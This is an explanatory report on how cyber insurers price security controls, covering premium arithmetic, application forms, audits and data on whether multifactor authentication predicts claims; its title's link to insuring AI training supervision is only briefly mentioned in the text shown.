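# Pricing Security Practices in Cyber Insurance, and What It Implies for Insuring AI Training Supervision

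## What an insurer needs before it can price a security practice

In cyber insurance, an insurer takes on part of a firm's financial losses from computer incidents, such as a theft of customer records or an attack with ransomware (malicious software that locks a firm's data until it pays). In return, the firm pays a yearly price, called the premium. Because bad security costs the insurer money, it has a reason to charge less where security is good, and for more than twenty years security experts and governments have hoped that this would push firms to protect themselves better. Whether it does depends on what an insurer can learn about a firm and whether it can use that knowledge to set a price. The same applies to the supervision of an AI model during its training, a practice that no outsider can see.

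### What the insurer pays for, and who takes part

Cyber insurance covers a firm's own losses (first-party cover) and what it owes to others (third-party cover). The American Academy of Actuaries' *An Introduction to Cyber* (2023), which draws on policy documents that insurers file with US state regulators, lists the first-party losses as income lost while systems are down, the response to a privacy breach, extortion, fraudulent transfers of funds, and damage to data and equipment. Payment for lost income usually starts only after a waiting period, often between 4 and 24 hours. Third-party cover pays for claims from customers whose data leaked, legal defense against those claims, and penalties from regulators. A firm can buy both kinds of cover as a stand-alone policy or as an endorsement, a small addition to another business policy.

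Cyber insurance involves four parties. The insured is the firm that buys the cover. A broker finds the policy and negotiates its terms, usually for a percentage of the premium. The insurer's underwriter, either a person or software, decides whether to cover the firm and at what price. A reinsurer insures the insurer. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*, written from a reinsurer's point of view, describes the reinsurer's job as helping insurers manage volatility and accumulation, which is the risk that one event hits many policyholders at once.

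Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, point out that a commission on the premium rewards a broker for negotiating broader cover with fewer security obligations rather than a lower price with more of them. Brokers also steer applicants towards the insurers with the least demanding application process, so an insurer that asks for more information may lose customers to its competitors.

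### How a premium is built

A premium has four parts:

Premium = (yearly chance of a claim × average cost of a claim) + expenses + margin for uncertainty + profit

The expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average cost. Suppose a firm has a 2% yearly chance of a claim that would cost $400,000 on average. Its expected loss is $8,000 a year. If the insurer adds $5,000 for its staff and the broker's commission, $2,000 for uncertainty and $1,000 for profit, the premium is $16,000, half of which covers expected claims. That share is close to the real loss ratio, which is the cost of claims as a percentage of premiums. *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements* (Hemenway, 2026) summarises the yearly report of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, and gives a loss ratio of 53% for 2025.

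Insurers add a margin for uncertainty for two reasons. With few past claims to study, they may misjudge the chance of a claim. Cyber losses can also arrive together, since thousands of firms run the same software and one flaw exposes them all. *Statement of Thomas Michael Finan* (Finan, 2016), given to a committee of the US Congress, describes an underwriter who feared that one big loss across hundreds of clients could put the company out of business. Fire insurers also face simultaneous losses, but a fire seldom spreads beyond a few buildings.

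If the invented firm adopts a security measure that halves its chance of a claim, the expected loss falls to $4,000, and the insurer can cut the premium by $4,000, or a quarter, without earning less. That is roughly the maximum discount, unless the measure also reduces the insurer's expenses or uncertainty. If the measure costs the firm $30,000 a year, the discount covers less than a seventh of the cost. The firm may still find the measure worthwhile because it also avoids losses that the policy would not have paid.

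### Controls, and the two problems they are meant to solve

Underwriters call a specific security measure a control. In fire insurance, the standard example is the sprinkler, which limits a fire but doesn't prevent it. Data backups similarly reduce the cost of an attack, while other controls reduce the chance of one. The best known of these is multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, much as a cash machine requires both a card and a PIN.

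If insurers cannot see which firms have which controls, they face adverse selection, in which riskier buyers want insurance more and the insurer cannot tell them from the rest. Suppose a flood insurer charges every household the same average price. Families beside the river are keener to buy than families on a hill, so the insurer will sell mostly to the riverside, pay more claims than it planned, raise the price, and lose its remaining customers on the hill. Firms with neglected systems are like the riverside families, except that the insurer cannot see which firms they are.

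Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care after buying insurance because somebody else bears the loss. In *Insurance and the Computer Industry*, Schneier (2001) gives the example of a warehouse owner who, if properly insured, does not care whether the warehouse burns down. Insurers respond by making policyholders bear part of every loss and by requiring precautions.

People disagree about how much the two problems have held back cyber insurance. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), the record of a meeting held that October, lists both among the things that discourage insurers from entering the market. Tyler Moore, a computer scientist who spoke there, thought the bigger obstacles were firms' ignorance of their own risk and the shared exposure from everyone using the same few platforms. The two views can be reconciled, because an insurer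 that sells little cover, with low limits, has not yet been much exposed to either problem.

### Four conditions

A discount for a control can in principle deal with both problems by attracting careful firms and giving careless ones a reason to change. It works only if four things are true, which an underwriter encounters in roughly this order.

1. The insurer can observe whether the firm follows the practice.
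2. The insurer knows how much the practice lowers losses.
3. The insurer can offer a reward large enough to matter to the firm.
4. The insurer can detect a false report.

Sprinklers meet all four fairly well. An inspector can see whether a building has them, and records of past fires show how much they save. The saving is large enough that owners install them, although much of the installation is due to building codes. After a fire, it is hard to pass off a building that had no sprinklers as one that did.

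Each of these requirements is hard to meet for cyber controls. Login rules and patching schedules are hard to observe because they are internal to the firm's systems, so the insurer mostly has to ask about them. Finan reported in 2016 that insurers had stopped sending corporate IT staff hundreds of detailed questions and usually asked 20 to 25 basic ones, enough to turn away only the worst-prepared companies. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and heard that a meeting or phone call often replaced the form for larger clients, and that some questions went unanswered.

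It is harder still to know how much a practice reduces claims. To price a control, an insurer needs to compare how often firms with it make a claim and how often similar firms without it do. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), written for an association of insurance companies, cites an estimate that simple measures such as MFA could have prevented more than 94% of data breaches in 2024. That estimate doesn't provide the comparison, because it is a judgement about firms that had a breach. Woods and Moore found that the underwriters they interviewed gave discounts for a firm's security as a whole and could not put a number on any one control.

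Cyber insurers may also never know as much as fire insurers do. At the 2012 workshop Jason Averill, a fire-safety engineer at the US standards institute NIST, explained that American fire statistics record what caught fire first each year, and that the pattern is stable enough to predict from. Most fires involve no human opponent. Arson made up about 7% of fires, and most arsonists were unsophisticated juveniles. Attackers on computers are usually skilled and change their methods when defences change, so the measured effect of a security control can go out of date, while that of a sprinkler hardly does.

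The third condition fails for many buyers because their premiums are too small. According to Hemenway, endorsements made up nearly 53% of the 5.8 million US cyber policies in force in 2025 but only 4% of the premium. That works out to something like $100 a policy, too little for any discount to pay for a security project. Larger buyers pay higher premiums, but their security costs are also higher, and Woods and Moore judge that most controls cost far more than they save in premium. They also argue that insurers cover only part of a firm's losses, so the firm gains more from a good control than its insurer does. A sensible firm would therefore have bought the control already, and a discount would reward it for something it had done anyway.

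A control can protect more than the firm that pays for it, because attackers use one firm's systems to reach another's. An insurer that covers both firms saves on claims from both, and could afford a larger discount than either firm's own risk would justify. In theory, this gives insurers a reason to spend on security, one that no single firm has. None of the underwriters whom Woods and Moore interviewed mentioned this reason, which suggests that it played little part in actual pricing.

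An insurer that cannot detect false reports gives a firm that lies about a security practice the same discount as a firm that paid for it. Careful firms then subsidise the rest, which is adverse selection again. The insurer can refuse to pay if it discovers the lie after an attack, but an insurer known for refusing claims has a harder time selling policies.

### The early hopes

In 2001, the security expert Bruce Schneier made the optimistic case that insurance would lead to good security being "rewarded in the marketplace". He argued that companies put alarms in their warehouses to get lower insurance premiums, and that computer security would go the same way. Insurers would ask which firewall a company used and charge accordingly. A finance director might see that the premium would fall by 50% if the company replaced insecure Windows systems with a secure version of Linux, and software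 makers with poor security would lose sales.

eWEEK's *Insurer* (August 2001) reported that J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers had begun charging clients up to 15% more if they ran Microsoft's web-server software, which the Code Red worm had just exploited on a huge scale. John Wurzler, the founder, relied on more than 400 security analyses his firm had done over three years. His reasoning was mostly about administrators rather than the code itself. He had found that administrators of open-source systems were better trained and stayed longer in their jobs, while turnover among Windows administrators could leave patches uninstalled. Clients who could show that their administrators followed best practice paid less.

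Wurzler cared about patching, but he could not easily observe it, so he based his rates on the software instead. Critics disputed the link between software and patching. One security expert said that Microsoft's servers were easier to maintain because all the patches came from one place. Emily Freeman of Marsh, a large broker, said that the industry was following the experiment with interest, but that no actuarial tables yet existed to justify different rates. Wurzler appeared to be the only insurer setting rates this way.

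Eleven years later the US Department of Homeland Security had the same hope. Its October 2012 workshop brought together 60 people, including insurers, corporate risk managers, security experts and academics. Finan, who launched the department's work on the subject, said afterwards that fire insurance had been its model. Officials hoped that brokers and underwriters could identify the cyber equivalents of sprinklers, which would then become conditions of cover. In 2016 he said they might get there one day but were "not there yet".

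Above all, the participants lacked data. They agreed that cover for breaches of personal data had done well, and they credited the public record that disclosure laws had created. No such record existed for other kinds of incident. A working group of insurers and corporate security chiefs then drew up 16 categories of information that companies might share anonymously, including which specific controls had failed. Finan told Congress that the department was not building a database of this information itself and had only convened the people who might want one.

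### A short timeline

- Late 1990s: insurers begin to sell cyber cover in its modern form, at first against liability for online content and data breaches. (Moore traces an earlier forerunner, for computer equipment and communications, to the late 1970s.)
- 2001: after the attacks of 11 September, insurers start to exclude cyber losses from general business policies, which leaves a gap for separate cover to fill.
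- 2003: California's data-breach law brings in a wave of buyers from the credit-card industry. Other states' disclosure laws follow, and with them the loss data that insurers lacked elsewhere.
- 2013: premiums worldwide are still below $1.5 billion, by Pain and Romanosky's account.
- 2019 to 2021: ransomware losses mount. The American Academy of Actuaries gives a loss ratio for US stand-alone policies of between 26% and 40% in the years 2015 to 2019, and of 56% in 2020. Premiums from US insurers more than double in two years, to $4.6 billion in 2021, as prices climb.
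- 2024: the US market shrinks for the first time, as Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, notes.
- 2025: US premiums recover to about $9.5 billion, while the number of claims reported by domestic insurers rises by 20%, to 56,323. Estimates of the world market differ: Pain and Romanosky put it at around $16 billion, and Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) at nearly $15 billion.
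- 2026: Swiss Re projects $16.4 billion for the full year, about two-thirds of it in North America. It estimates that 60 to 70% of large companies have cover, against 10 to 20% of small and medium-sized ones and 5 to 10% of the very smallest.

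## Application forms: what insurers ask about security

Insurers learn most of what they know about an applicant's security from an application or proposal form, a questionnaire that the applicant fills in. In the early 2000s the answers mattered little for the price. John Merchant, an underwriter quoted in Claims Journal in 2012, said that insurers had at first set rates by revenue. Under that system, he said, a clothes hanger maker with $1 billion in revenue would have paid a higher premium than a radiology clinic with $20 million, even though the clinic held years of patient files and was the greater risk. By 2012 underwriters wanted to know about the records a firm held and the controls that protected them, and a new applicant typically filled in 15 to 20 pages.

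### How a firm applies

A firm usually applies through its broker. The insurer Tokio Marine HCC's current American form (2026) is five pages long. The applicant gives its revenue, number of employees, websites and the number of personal records it holds, then answers questions about its controls, its most important suppliers and any incidents in the past three years. A company officer must sign the form. Anybody in the firm may answer the questions about controls, while the person in charge of network security must complete only a section giving their contact details and whether an outside company runs the firm's security.

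The person who signs an application may know little about the answers. At-Bay's *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2025) allows a chief executive, finance chief, general counsel or risk manager, among others, to sign. The signer declares that the statements are true to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. At a small firm, the person who knows the login settings may work for an outside IT company and never see the form.

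How far an insurer looks beyond the application form depends on the applicant's size. For *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020) held a 90-minute focus group with 12 insurance professionals, including underwriters, actuaries and claims specialists. AXIS, an insurer, sponsored the research. The participants said that large applicants might present their security in detail and send their chief information security officer to a meeting. They said insurers often got only the form from small applicants, because there were too many to assess individually and they would see close scrutiny as a reason to buy elsewhere.

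Insurers also vary the form. In *CyberRisk Applications and Forms*, the American insurer Travelers lists a short version for new applicants with revenues of $50 million or less. Insurers may follow up with phone interviews, site visits, audits or automated scans. These checks take staff time, and a small premium doesn't pay for much of it. The largest buyers are therefore the most likely to face an outside assessment, even though small firms are less likely to have someone on staff who can answer the questions accurately.

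Underwriters can learn things from a meeting that they can't learn from a form. Members of the focus group said they paid attention to how rigorously a security chief answered and whether the answers reflected current technology. One considered such impressions at least as important as anything measurable. But impressions are hard to compare between applicants, so an insurer can't easily test later whether they were right.

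Most policies last a year, and insurers learn little about their clients during that time. Underwriters in the focus group said that clients had to report an acquisition only if it exceeded a threshold, such as 15% of revenue. A university could buy a small payment processor, which would change its risk considerably, without having to tell its insurer. At renewal, brokers for large clients sometimes sent an application that covered only changes to the business and recent claims. At-Bay's renewal form also requires applicants to disclose any past or expected change to their security answers.

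### What researchers found in the forms

Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues at Oxford (2017) published the first systematic study of what insurers ask, *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms*. They collected 24 British and American forms dating from 2008 to 2016 and matched each question to two lists of recommended practice: ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard, and the Critical Security Controls, a ranked list of 20 measures from the non-profit Center for Internet Security.

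Most insurers asked about the same few topics. Of the 24 forms, 23 had a question about protection from malware, 22 about compliance with laws and contracts, 19 about backups and 18 about encryption. No form had a question about keeping an inventory of devices or of software, the top two items on the ranked list, or about controlling administrator accounts, the fifth item. The list labels its first five controls essential.

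Woods and colleagues called the mismatch worrying and offered several explanations. Insurers care most about losses they have to pay for, and encryption and backups reduce the cost of data breaches and lost data, which policies cover. Insurers also sell one-year contracts, so they prefer controls that work at once over ones that take years to help, such as appointing a security chief. Underwriters might ask the more technical questions in interviews. The insurers' choice of controls may also be better than the standard's, because insurers see which incidents cost money. The forms alone cannot show whether this is so, because they contain no claims data.

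A larger study by Adriko and Nurse (2024), *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, collected 68 forms from 2016 to 2023, of which 29 were British, 26 American and 13 Australian. Insurers asked an average of 26 questions about security, close to the 20 to 25 that Finan reported in 2016, but the number ranged from fewer than five to 168.

Adriko and Nurse compared the forms with three standards. The simplest is Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme with five technical themes. Firewalls appeared in 84% of forms, malware protection in 79%, security updates in 74%, secure configuration in 69% and control of user access in 60%. These figures slightly overstate how well the forms cover each theme, because a single question on a theme counted as full coverage.

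Many insurers' application forms leave out whole areas covered by ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Almost all the insurers (97%) asked something about day-to-day operations such as patching and backups, but 60% asked nothing about how the applicant manages incidents, and half asked nothing about its security policies.

The forms had their widest gaps when compared with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which sorts security into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Nearly every form contained a question about protection, but more than 80% contained none about responding to an attack, and 96% contained none about recovery. The recovery figure overstates the gap, because the framework places backups under protection. Some insurers also provide their own specialists after an attack and may see less need to ask. Still, when Nurse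 and colleagues asked their focus group which controls were most effective, the most common answer was the ability to respond to an incident.

### What underwriters say they lack

Members of the focus group most wanted to know whether controls worked. A firm might get credit for reporting an automated training programme even as its staff failed more of the simulated phishing emails each time. Adriko and Nurse found the same weakness in the forms. Insurers often asked whether a firm had intrusion detection software, but none asked in detail how the firm had set it up.

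An insurer could ask for results instead, such as the share of staff who fall for a test phishing email. One participant doubted that insurers would get this information, because the security manager who talks to the broker would have to supply figures that might make the manager look bad.

Participants also wanted to know whether firms tested their backups, what training they gave their staff, and what they planned for the coming year. An underwriter complained of hearing that a client would move its systems to the cloud but getting no information about the plan or what would happen if it failed. An actuary wanted to know which cloud providers each client relied on, to judge how many claims one outage could cause.

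Poorly worded questions also lose information. The focus group discussed the question "Do you perform penetration tests on a quarterly basis?" (A penetration test is an attack that a firm commissions against itself.) A firm that tests every month may feel obliged to answer no, and will then look worse than one that tests every three months. Adriko and Nurse found the opposite fault, vagueness, in a question about whether the applicant "regularly" applies updates, since each firm can decide for itself what counts as regular.

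### How the questions changed after the ransomware losses

Insurers' forms from 2008 to 2016 asked whether the applicant backed up its data and sometimes whether it kept a copy off-site. None of those questions matched the recommendation to keep a copy that the firm's own computers cannot reach. Ransomware made the old questions inadequate because an attacker inside the network will try to encrypt or delete every backup within reach. At-Bay now asks whether the applicant keeps backups offline or with a cloud provider. Tokio Marine HCC asks whether anyone can alter the backups, whether the firm keeps them separate from its network, how often it makes them, and how long it would need to restore essential functions after a widespread attack.

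Insurers also began asking much more about logins. Adriko and Nurse note that another research team found few questions about access control in 34 American questionnaires from 2007 to 2017. By the early 2020s, some insurers were asking about it on separate forms. On AIG's *CyberEdge Ransomware Supplemental Questionnaire*, the applicant picks the description that best fits how its employees log in remotely. On a Travelers (2023) form devoted to multi-factor authentication (MFA), the applicant confirmed that it required MFA for web-based email and all remote access.

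The wording grew stricter too. In Tokio Marine HCC's *NGP Cyber Liability Insurance Renewal Application* (2021), an applicant whose staff could read email through a web page had to say whether it enforced MFA there. The company's 2026 form has these questions, among others:

- "Is MFA implemented and enforced to secure all remote access to your network", for employees and third parties alike?
- Is it implemented and enforced to secure "all local access to privileged user accounts"?
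- Does it secure "all remote access to privileged user accounts"?
- If users can read email through a web application or a non-corporate device, "is MFA implemented and enforced?"

A privileged account belongs to an administrator, who can change settings and install software across the network. An applicant that ticks yes to the MFA question also promises that MFA was in place before the policy began and will stay in place until it ends a year later.

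Adriko and Nurse nevertheless found fewer changes than they had expected between their forms and those from 2008 to 2016. They suggested that it might be too early for insurers to have fully revised their questions. Change is also hard to see in their sample because only 29 of the 68 forms date from 2020 or later and the analysis pools all the years. The newer forms from individual insurers show a clear shift towards ransomware, but they were not chosen to be representative.

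### Taking one question apart

A firm that requires MFA only when employees connect to its network from home can truthfully answer yes to the application question "Do you use MFA?" An attacker with a stolen password can still read an employee's email through a web browser. An attacker who gets into one office computer can use a stolen administrator password to take over the rest.

Insurers now divide the question in different ways. On a short form from the insurance technology company Sayata, one answer covers email, remote access and network administration. The table lists the answers the invented firm should give, assuming its administrators also connect from home through the protected login.

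| Question | Truthful answer | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you use MFA?" | Yes | The firm has MFA somewhere |
| Sayata: email, remote access and network administration together | No | Something is missing, but not which part |
| At-Bay: email and remote access separately | No for email, yes for remote access | Email is unprotected; nothing about administrators |
| Tokio Marine HCC: remote access, web email, administrators and backups separately | Yes for remote access and for administrators working remotely; no for the rest | Where each gap is |

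Another drawback of a combined question is that a hurried applicant who sees "remote access" and knows the firm has MFA there may tick yes for all of it.

An insurer that wanted to close the remaining gaps would need answers to follow-up questions such as these:

- Which systems does MFA protect? Remote access, web email, cloud applications and backups are separate places for an attacker to get in or do damage.
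- Whose logins does it cover? Travelers asked about employees, contractors and outside service providers, since an attacker can use a supplier's account as easily as an employee's.
- Can a user skip it? Sayata's wording is "enabled", which could describe a feature that half the staff have never switched on. Tokio Marine HCC's word is "enforced".
- Do administrators need it inside the office as well as outside? Ransomware gangs often log in as administrators from a computer they have already taken over.
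- What protects accounts that no person uses? Programs also have accounts, often with wide powers, and a program cannot pick up a phone to approve a login.
- What is the second proof? An attacker can trick an employee into typing a texted code into a fake website. A physical security key that checks the website's address prevents that.
- What share of accounts has it, and how does the firm know? A percentage from the login system is worth more than a manager's impression.

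Tokio Marine HCC asks about much of this list, but for MFA it asks only for the provider's name, not the method. One provider may offer both text-message codes and physical keys, so the insurer learns little about how strong the applicant's MFA is.

Questions that cover every system at once also fail. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, many insurers ask whether MFA is in place for all applications and APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data). A firm with MFA on everything except one old stock-control program must answer no, so the insurer cannot tell it from a firm with no MFA at all. This gives the firm a strong reason to answer yes anyway. Even narrower questions can be unclear. In one case that went to court, Travelers had asked about "administrative or privileged access", but according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, the question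 did not mention the servers at the centre of the dispute.

### Long forms lose customers, short forms learn little

Seven follow-up questions on one control would take up more than a quarter of the average form in Adriko and Nurse's sample. An insurer that asked seven questions about each of ten controls would need 70 questions, and many applicants would go elsewhere. Woods and colleagues cite a 2015 industry survey in which the application process was the second-largest obstacle to selling cyber cover. A claims specialist in the focus group said that too many questions were onerous for the applicant, but "if you don't ask enough questions it comes back to bite you".

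An insurer that asks too many questions loses the sale this month, while one that asks too few may pay for it in claims a year or two later and may never know which missing question was to blame. Competition makes the lost sale harder to ignore. An underwriter in the focus group thought that a client who had not improved its security in 12 months should pay more, because attackers' methods would have advanced. But if the insurer raised the price by 5 or 10%, a competitor would sell the policy at last year's price.

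Insurers have tried to get more information from each question. Chubb's *Cyber ERM Proposal Form* (2022) lets the applicant tick every method that secures its remote access and give the percentage of laptops and phones that it manages centrally. Both formats take about as long to answer as a yes-or-no question and give the insurer more information. Chubb's *Cyber ERM Short Proposal Form* (2022) reduces MFA on backups to one box in a list of protections. At-Bay marks many technical questions as optional and accepts "unknown" as an answer to several of them, which is more useful than a guess, but its two MFA questions require a yes or no.

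Detailed answers can also help attackers. Adriko and Nurse point to a form that required applicants to give the make and model of their firewall and the version of their antivirus software. Hackers have attacked several insurers, including CNA, AXA and Tokio Marine, and anyone who stole an insurer's completed forms would learn how thousands of its clients defend themselves.

### Replacing the form with audits or data feeds

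Hanson and Straub (2026), in *Cyber Insurance, Audit, and Policy*, recommend independent audits, in which an outsider examines a firm's controls and gives a formal opinion. They argue that an insurer that cannot verify an applicant's checklist depends entirely on self-reporting, which may be wrong, and that it is better to find a missing control before a claim than after one.

The obstacle to audits is their cost. The invented firm from the previous section pays a $16,000 premium, which includes $5,000 for the insurer's staff and the broker's commission. A $20,000 audit would cost more than the whole premium, whoever paid for it. Hanson and Straub suggest that insurers first use audits that firms already undergo, such as those that American law requires of listed companies, or the SOC 2 reports that technology suppliers use to reassure their customers. Where no such audit exists and the risk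 is high, they suggest that an insurer could require one every few years, or audit a different part of the firm's systems each year.

Reusing audits would most help large and regulated firms, which insurers already meet in person. A plumbing company with 30 employees has no SOC 2 report to reuse. Audits can also miss things, because traditional auditors examine a sample, and the highest level of assurance they offer is "reasonable", not absolute. An audit of a firm's financial controls may cover only the computer systems that handle its accounts.

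Software could make the checking cheaper. Hanson and Straub think that automated tools could examine a whole network continuously instead of a sample once a year, and that insurers might offer lower rates to firms that use them. If the insurer received the results, it would have a data feed from inside the firm. For example, with read-only access to the system that controls the firm's logins, it could count the accounts without MFA instead of asking whether the firm enforces it. If an administrator switched MFA off, the insurer would find out that month, whereas a form would not reveal the change until the next renewal, if at all. At least one British insurer has taken a small step in this direction by asking users of Microsoft's office software for their Secure Score, which Microsoft calculates from a customer's security settings.

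The case for audits and feeds so far rests mostly on argument. Hanson and Straub searched for earlier work on external audits and the price of cyber insurance and found only five papers. They did not test their proposals with an insurer, and they give no figures on whether audited firms make fewer claims than firms that only fill in a form.

A feed would also have gaps. It would cover only the systems the firm connects, and a neglected server in a branch office is the one most likely to be left out. It records settings, so it would show that employees have MFA but not that one of them approves every login request without looking. Firms may also refuse to take part. When Nurse and colleagues raised the idea of pooling insurers' data, an actuary replied that some clients would not even send their information to their own broker: "People are insanely protective." A live connection to a firm's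 login system is a much bigger request than a completed form, and an insurer with thousands of these connections would be a more valuable target for attackers than any of its clients.

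## Whether reported controls predict claims: the case of multifactor authentication

To price a control, an insurer has to compare the claim rates of firms that report it on their application forms with those of firms that don't. Large brokers are well placed to make this comparison because their clients describe their security when they look for cover, and brokers can see claims across all the insurers they deal with.

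### Joining questionnaires to claims

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, compares the controls that clients reported, including multifactor authentication (MFA), with their cyber incidents. It joins two private databases. One holds clients' answers to Marsh's Cyber Self-Assessment, a questionnaire with hundreds of questions. The other holds incidents that American clients have reported to insurers since 2010, including notices of circumstances, which tell an insurer about an incident that did not lead to an insured loss. The analysis uses incidents from November 2020 to November 2021, when ransomware losses were still rising.

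They turned every answer into a yes or a no. Where clients had picked from a menu, the analysts set a cut-off. For one question about managing devices, only coverage of 75% to 100% counted as a yes. For each question they then calculated its signal strength:

Signal strength = share of "no" firms that had an incident ÷ share of "yes" firms that had one

Suppose 60 of 500 firms without a control had an incident, and 80 of 1,000 firms with it did. The rates are 12% and 8%, so the signal strength, which is their ratio, is 1.5. A signal strength of 1 means that the insurer learns nothing from the answer, and one below 1 means that firms with the control had incidents more often.

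The measure ignores the size of losses, which an insurer needs to estimate to set a price. An incident that cost millions counted the same as a notice that cost the insurer nothing. The analysts also studied only controls that should make successful attacks rarer, so they excluded backups and response planning, which mainly reduce the losses from an attack. Relying on self-reported answers is a smaller drawback, because an underwriter usually has to set prices using the same kind of answers, whether or not they are true.

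The table lists seven of the ten highest scores. The last column is calculated from the other two and shows how far the incident rate of firms that answered yes falls below the average for all firms.

| Control the firm reports | Signal strength | Firms reporting it | "Yes" firms' rate, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% | 15% lower |
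| Management of administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% lower |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% | 18% lower |
| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 47% lower |
| Test phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 8% lower |
| Patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% | 21% lower |
| Opening email attachments in an isolated test environment | 1.56 | 75% | 12% lower |

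Marsh McLennan scored hardening far above every other control, but only 4% of firms reported not having it. The incident rate across all firms was 9.6%, so a score of 5.58 implies that about 8% of the firms with hardening had an incident, against about 45% of those without. In a sample of 1,000 firms, only 40 would lack hardening, and 18 of those would have had an incident. If five of the 18 had avoided one, the score would drop to about 4. Marsh McLennan published neither the number of firms nor margins of error, so a reader can't tell how much of the score is due to chance.

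The high score is also of limited use to an underwriter. An insurer could charge the 4% much more, or refuse them, but it learns little about the other 96%, whose rate is only 15% below average. Fast patching of high-severity flaws has less than half the signal strength, yet it separates firms better because few do it. Marsh McLennan similarly advised its clients that a control their peers lack could make them more attractive to insurers.

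### The scores for MFA

No MFA question made the top ten. The self-assessment had three of them:

- Requiring MFA for all remote logins to the company network scored 1.25.
- Requiring it for all administrator accounts, wherever the user is, scored 0.85.
- Requiring it for access to the most critical or sensitive data scored 0.84.

A score of 0.85 means that firms requiring MFA for administrators had about 18% more incidents than firms that did not. Marsh McLennan concluded that the control had no discernible effect by itself. The difference could be due to chance. Or some firms may have begun requiring MFA for administrators after an attack and before filling in the questionnaire, so the data would show the control alongside an earlier incident. Larger firms may also be more likely both to have the control and to be attacked.

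Firms that answered yes to all three questions did better, with a score of 1.44, which means 31% fewer incidents than the comparison group. Marsh McLennan described that group as organizations that had not implemented "these MFA controls", so it is unclear whether they lacked all three or only one. The company concluded that MFA works when a firm applies it broadly. That is plausible, since an attacker needs only one unprotected way in. But a firm that answers yes to all three questions probably also patches quickly and trains its staff, and the calculation would count the benefit of those habits as an effect of MFA.

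By 2025, asking whether a firm had MFA had become much less useful for telling firms apart. Marsh McLennan repeated the analysis that year using answers from thousands of organizations. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) gives MFA adoption rates approaching 90% to 100%. If 95% of firms had MFA and its score were still 1.44, firms with it would have an incident rate only 2% below average.

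The remaining differences lie in how firms use the control. According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), firms with phishing-resistant MFA, such as physical security keys, were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other kinds of MFA, which is equivalent to a signal strength of 1.1. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Each additional 25% of computers with endpoint detection, software that watches a machine for signs of an attack, was associated with a 10% fall in breaches. Going from no computers to all of them would therefore correspond to a fall of between a third and 40%.

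Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports the same pattern for other controls. Endpoint detection was more effective when firms let it block attacks, and realistic phishing exercises mattered more than frequent ones. These findings support insurers' practice of adding more follow-up questions to their forms.

Some of the reported changes since 2023 may be changes in wording. Risk & Insurance reports that the share of firms "setting target windows" for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, but the 53% in 2023 were firms that aimed to patch within seven days. If the newer figure includes firms with slower targets, much of the rise would disappear. The magazine also listed response planning first among effective measures, whereas Marsh ranked it fifth, behind hardening, endpoint detection, monitoring and staff training.

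### Strong protection for accounts, weak prediction for firms

A signal strength of 1.44 looks odd beside the best-known result on MFA, that it stops about 99% of account takeovers. That figure comes from a paper by Microsoft researchers, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023). It studied business accounts on Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for organizations, between April and September 2022.

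Microsoft cannot simply count takeovers, because many victims change their passwords and tell nobody, and it would cost too much to review billions of accounts by hand. The researchers borrowed a method that epidemiologists use for conditions that people underreport:

1. Specialists reviewed a sample of sessions on accounts with suspicious activity and confirmed 1,525 takeovers among accounts with MFA and 15,195 among accounts without it.
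2. The researchers used random samples of all accounts to estimate what fraction of the true total those reviews had caught. It was about 2 to 3% for accounts with MFA and about 0.2% for the rest.
3. They divided the confirmed takeovers by these fractions, which gave about 59,000 takeovers with MFA and 7.1 million without.

These totals amount to 0.0079% of accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of those without, a reduction of 99.22%. The result depends heavily on the second step. There were ten times as many confirmed takeovers without MFA as with it, and the correction increased the ratio to about 120.

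A separate test in the same paper is more convincing because it depends much less on whether careful organizations are more likely to have MFA. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, the researchers found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had tried to use the password. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attempts. The attackers already had the right password, so most of them would presumably have got in without a second check. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1%.

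Microsoft sells the products it tested, but researchers at Google got similar results for consumer accounts in 2019. They found that MFA and other login checks stopped all automated attacks but only 76% of targeted ones.

The account result and the firm result can both be true. A firm has many accounts, and one gap can undo the protection of the rest. Take an invented firm with 200 accounts and assume that each account faces Meyer and colleagues' average risk, independently of the others. Over the five months of the study, the chance that an attacker takes over at least one account would be:

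- 87% if no account has MFA
- 11% if 190 accounts have it and 10 do not
- 1.6% if all 200 have it

The firm with ten gaps is seven times as exposed as the firm with none, yet both would probably answer yes to "Do you use MFA?" Real attackers look for the gaps, so the true difference may be larger. A firm with a single gap also has to answer no to a strictly worded question. When both the "yes" and "no" groups contain partly protected firms, their claim rates differ less.

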